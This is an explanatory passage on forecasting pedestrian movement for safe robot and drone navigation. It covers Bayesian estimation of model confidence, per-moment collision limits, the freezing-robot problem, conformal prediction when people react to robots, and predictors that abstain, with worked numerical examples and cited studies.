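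A simplified example shows how quickly the weights can change. Suppose β is either 0 or 3, with equal weight on each, and the person has two possible actions that differ by one unit of value. With a β of 0, she takes the worse action half the time. With a β of 3, she takes it only 4.7% of the time. If she takes the worse action:

P(β = 0 | worse action) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.91

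The predicted chance that she takes the better action next falls from 73% to 54%. If she had taken the better action, the weight on β = 0 would have fallen only to 0.34, because someone choosing at random also takes the better action half the time.

If a person walks predictably for a long time, the software could become slow to notice a change. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the weights slightly back towards an equal split before each update, so that older observations count for less. The table continues the example with an invented shift of 10%.

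| What the person does | Weight on β = 0 without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better action ten times | 0.2% | 6% |
| Then takes the worse action once | 2% | 54% |
| Takes it a second time | 15% | 92% |
| Takes it a third time | 65% | 99% |

### A 1% limit

The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. To calculate this probability, it adds up the chances of the person being at each position within a rectangle around the drone. The rectangle includes a safety zone 30 centimetres across and the farthest the drone could stray from its plan. FaSTrack, an earlier planning method, calculates that distance in advance, assuming the worst conditions the designers allow for, such as wind of a certain strength.

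The limit applies to each moment separately, not to the whole flight. A path with a 0.9% chance of collision at each of ten moments would meet the limit, although the chance of a collision somewhere along it could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, but argue that the drone can correct for it by replanning as new observations arrive.

The drone has to plan ahead because it is much slower than the person. It moves at up to 0.25 m/s in any one direction, while she walks at about 1 m/s. The drone takes 0.6 seconds to move 15 centimetres, half the width of the safety zone, and she walks 60 centimetres in that time.

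### Testing on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They then replayed each walk in a simulation with a quadcopter flying through the same space. They compared the version that estimates β with two versions that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 (low confidence in the model) and one at 10 (high confidence).

| Set-up | Smallest distance from the person | Flight time |
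|---|---|---|
| Known goal, no obstacle | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill unknown to the drone | Largest with estimated β | Shortest with estimated β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

Estimating β therefore did no harm when the model was right, and helped when the model left something out. But the person in the simulation was a recording and couldn't react to the drone, which guaranteed one of the method's main assumptions, that the person ignores the robot. The two fixed values of β were also extremes, and the researchers didn't test a constant between them, which might have done nearly as well. They also flew a real drone around a walking person, but only as a demonstration.

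Later work has made the method fast enough for busier places. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier real-world demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people, because the software had to go through every position a person might reach. The new version samples many possible walks and simulates them in parallel on a graphics processor, which lets it make 125 predictions a second and follow several people. It also estimates β and the person's goal together, so a shopper can appear to walk purposefully towards one shelf and erratically towards another. One of the paper's planners heavily penalises positions with a collision probability of 10% or more, a much looser limit than the drone's 1%.

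### What a low β leaves out

A low β means that the model fits the person's movement badly, but it doesn't identify the cause. The project's web page, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, gives the example of a bee entering the room. People dodging a bee, avoiding a spill or looking for lost keys could all produce the same low β, although they will move differently over the next few seconds. The drone can estimate a person's goal at the same time as β, but only from the goals on its list.

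A wider forecast can still be useful when the model doesn't include the person's actual goal. Uber's software in Tempe did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of an object it labelled a bicycle. A model with a low β would still have given some probability to the object moving sideways.

But a low β can also make a forecast too narrow. Suppose the software predicts in half-second steps and a woman walks at 1 m/s towards a place that isn't on its list. After four seconds, she is four metres away. With a β of 0, the model assumes she picks a new random direction at every step, so many of the steps cancel out. It typically puts her only about 1.4 metres from her start (0.5 × √8) and assigns almost no probability to her true position. This may be why the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people avoiding the spill than the drone that estimated β, even though the fixed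 setting was meant to be cautious. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) warn more generally, in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, that updating a human model from observations can make a robot less safe if the assumptions about how people choose their actions are wrong.

The method also responds only after the person has deviated from the model. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb for a car to pass is behaving as expected, so β stays high until she steps out. By then, a car travelling at 40 km/h may be too close to stop. Her head or shoulders might move earlier, but the drone's model treats a person as a point on the floor, so it doesn't use these cues.

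### The freezing robot

A cautious forecast can leave a robot with no clear path. Suppose a robot 70 centimetres wide has to pass a person 50 centimetres wide who is standing in the middle of a three-metre corridor. If the robot keeps to the wall, it has 55 centimetres to spare. It can pass if its planner allows for a forecast error of 50 centimetres, but not if it allows for 60.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate forecasts would not solve the problem, because uncertainty has little to do with it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) restates their argument that even with perfect predictions of everyone's path, a robot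 could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation.

For example, a robot may meet three people walking side by side down a narrow corridor. If it assumes that they will continue exactly as they are, it will find no way past them, however accurately it knows their positions. But they would probably move aside for someone coming towards them.

Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. Their planner, as described in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), finds the most probable combination of future paths for everyone, including the robot. The robot follows its path until the next observation, when the planner recalculates. The planner can choose a path through the group because the model predicts that people will make room.

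*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, supports this approach with 488 runs in real crowds. But Stratton and colleagues found that people in a small workspace often didn't return the robot's cooperation. A planner may freeze if it expects too little cooperation, or drive into someone's way if it expects too much.

Robots can also try to avoid situations where they are likely to get stuck. *Frozone* (2020) identifies areas where the robot might freeze and steers around them. This reduces freezing but, according to the paper, can't eliminate it without people's cooperation.

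### Conformal prediction

The drone's 1% limit is only as reliable as its model of the person. Conformal prediction instead uses the errors that a predictor has made in the past, and it works with any predictor. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain the basic method. Researchers collect n forecasts, measure how far each one missed, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To include the true position with a probability of at least 1 − α, they draw a circle around each new forecast with this radius:

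radius = error number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and an α of 0.1, the radius is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the next person has at least a 90% chance of being within 0.8 metres of the forecast.

The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Nobody has to specify how people move, and the guarantee still holds if the predictor is poor, though the circle is larger.

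This guarantee is an average over everyone, so it may not protect the people most at risk. If 95% of pedestrians walk straight and 5% turn into the road, a 90% circle could miss every person who turns and still be correct for 90% of pedestrians overall.

The guarantee also weakens as a robot has to avoid more people over more prediction steps. Huang and colleagues use an α of 0.05 and predict five steps ahead. For one person, the probability of staying inside all five circles is at least 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75%. For ten people, the same calculation gives −150%, which guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee for all ten would require an α of 0.002 and at least 499 past errors for each prediction step.

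*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) also uses conformal prediction for body movements, putting a sphere around the predicted position of each joint. The aim is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but only for a set-up and a range of human movements defined in advance. These conditions are easier to enforce around a factory robot than on a street.

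### When people react to the robot

People often move differently in response to a robot, which can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a company measures its forecast errors while its cars drive slowly. If it uses the results to justify driving faster, pedestrians will behave differently, and the old errors may no longer be a good estimate of the new ones. Measuring the errors again would produce new circles and therefore a new driving plan, and people would react to that plan too.

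Huang and colleagues resolve this circular dependence with a simulator. Their software makes a plan, simulates how people react, measures the forecast errors in that simulation and plans again with the new circles. The guarantee requires the plan and the simulated reactions to converge, and an acceptable path to exist. If none exists, the robot continues with its last workable plan, and the guarantee expires after five steps.

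In tests with ten simulated people, the circles contained the whole predicted path 93% of the time, compared with 85% for circles based on crowds without a robot. This didn't make the robot safer, since it reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the new circles and 99% with the others. The test also favoured the new method because the same rules controlled the people in the simulator and those in the test, and real people may react differently.

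Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for reactions instead of simulating them. The robot starts with a radius known to be safe, follows one plan many times and measures the errors. Before changing the plan, the software enlarges the measured radius by the most that people's paths could change in response. In one test with simulated drones, the initial radius was 8 metres and the measured one was 1.31 metres. With a reaction factor of 0.6, the next radius was:

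(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / (1 + 0.6) = 3.82 metres

After five such updates, it was about 1 metre.

The team also simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, and deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. The prediction regions were meant to contain the pedestrian's actual path 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal regions based on a pedestrian who doesn't react almost never contained it. Remeasuring the errors without the extra margin also missed the target in the early rounds. The new method stayed at or above the target.

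This guarantee requires a limit on how much people's paths change for a given change in the robot's plan. Such a limit may be reasonable for someone who moves over a little as a car approaches, but not for someone deciding whether to cross. If the car brakes slightly earlier, she may cross instead of waiting, so two nearly identical plans can lead to her being in places several metres apart.

A robot can also keep adjusting its circles as it drives. In *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the circles grow after a miss and shrink slightly after a correct forecast. If the target is one miss in ten, the main adjustment is nine times as large after a miss as after a correct forecast. The circles therefore settle at a size where about one forecast in ten misses, whatever causes the errors, including people's reactions.

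This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so all the misses could occur in one crowded minute after an hour in an empty hallway. It also includes an allowance that only halves between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. At ten steps a second, the robot reaches the first in less than two minutes and the second after more than a day. Finally, the guarantee excludes people the robot failed to track and moments when the software could not certify any action, including braking, as safe. Guo and colleagues do not report how often these exceptions occurred.

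Their planner reduces freezing. It first finds a path that avoids the circles if possible, then checks whether the path stays outside them. If it doesn't, the planner checks several ways of waiting, slowing or turning, and the robot brakes if none passes. In a simulation with eight people walking towards the robot, it reached its goal in nine of ten runs and took 39 seconds on average. A rival planner that treated its circles as strict limits took 102 seconds on average and never reached the goal within the time allowed.

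The table compares what each method promises and whether the promise still holds when people react.

| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | If people react to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating β (Fisac and colleagues) | Estimated collision risk of at most 1% at each planned moment | The model fits for some value of β, and the person ignores the robot | No guarantee, but the forecast spreads if the reaction looks erratic |
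| Ordinary conformal prediction | A chosen share of positions falls inside the circles | New cases resemble the old ones | No guarantee |
| Huang and colleagues | A minimum probability of avoiding everyone over the next few steps | The simulator is realistic, the plan settles and a path exists | Holds if people react as simulated |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A minimum probability of safety each time the robot follows a plan | A safe starting radius and a known limit on reactions | Holds within that limit |
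| Guo and colleagues | A limit on how often the robot gets too close, averaged over a long time | The robot tracks everyone and can certify an action, or the moment counts as an exception | Holds on average |

### Predictors that decline to answer

A predictor can also withhold a forecast when its uncertainty is too high, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls selective prediction. The system then passes the case to a person or a more powerful model, or collects more data. Researchers can set the uncertainty threshold so that the remaining forecasts are accurate enough, but that accuracy applies only to cases like those they used to set the threshold.

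A system that makes no prediction when its confidence is low may leave out the cases that matter most. Suppose a model that predicts whether pedestrians will cross is right 90% of the time overall, and 97% of the time for the 80% of pedestrians where its confidence is highest. It is then right for only 62% of the rest, who may include people half hidden by parked cars.

When a model declines to predict what a person will do, a moving car still has to choose a speed while it waits for a better forecast, so its designers must decide what it does when it is unsure. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes keeping a prediction from authorising an action. Slowing down is often sensible, but a robot that always stops when it is unsure can freeze, just like one with very wide forecasts.

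A slow robot can sometimes ask a person what they intend. In *PACT* (2026), a household assistant asks "What is your true intent?" when its predictions conflict, up to a daily limit. Asking would be of little use to a car approaching someone at a kerb.

To abstain, a system must also detect when its predictions are unreliable, and current models often don't. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that plan a robot's actions from instructions. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, they declined to act in only 2.6% of cases and usually guessed. Giving models in the GPT-5.4 family more time to reason made them decline less often. These tests used language rather than movement, but a model that predicts whether pedestrians will cross has shown a similar weakness. In an example from *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*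 (2026), parked cars hid the lower half of a pedestrian's body. The model gave a 23% chance of crossing. One of its measures of uncertainty was 0.053, almost the same as the 0.055 for someone walking across a marked crosswalk in full view, so a rule that withheld predictions based on that measure would have treated both cases alike.
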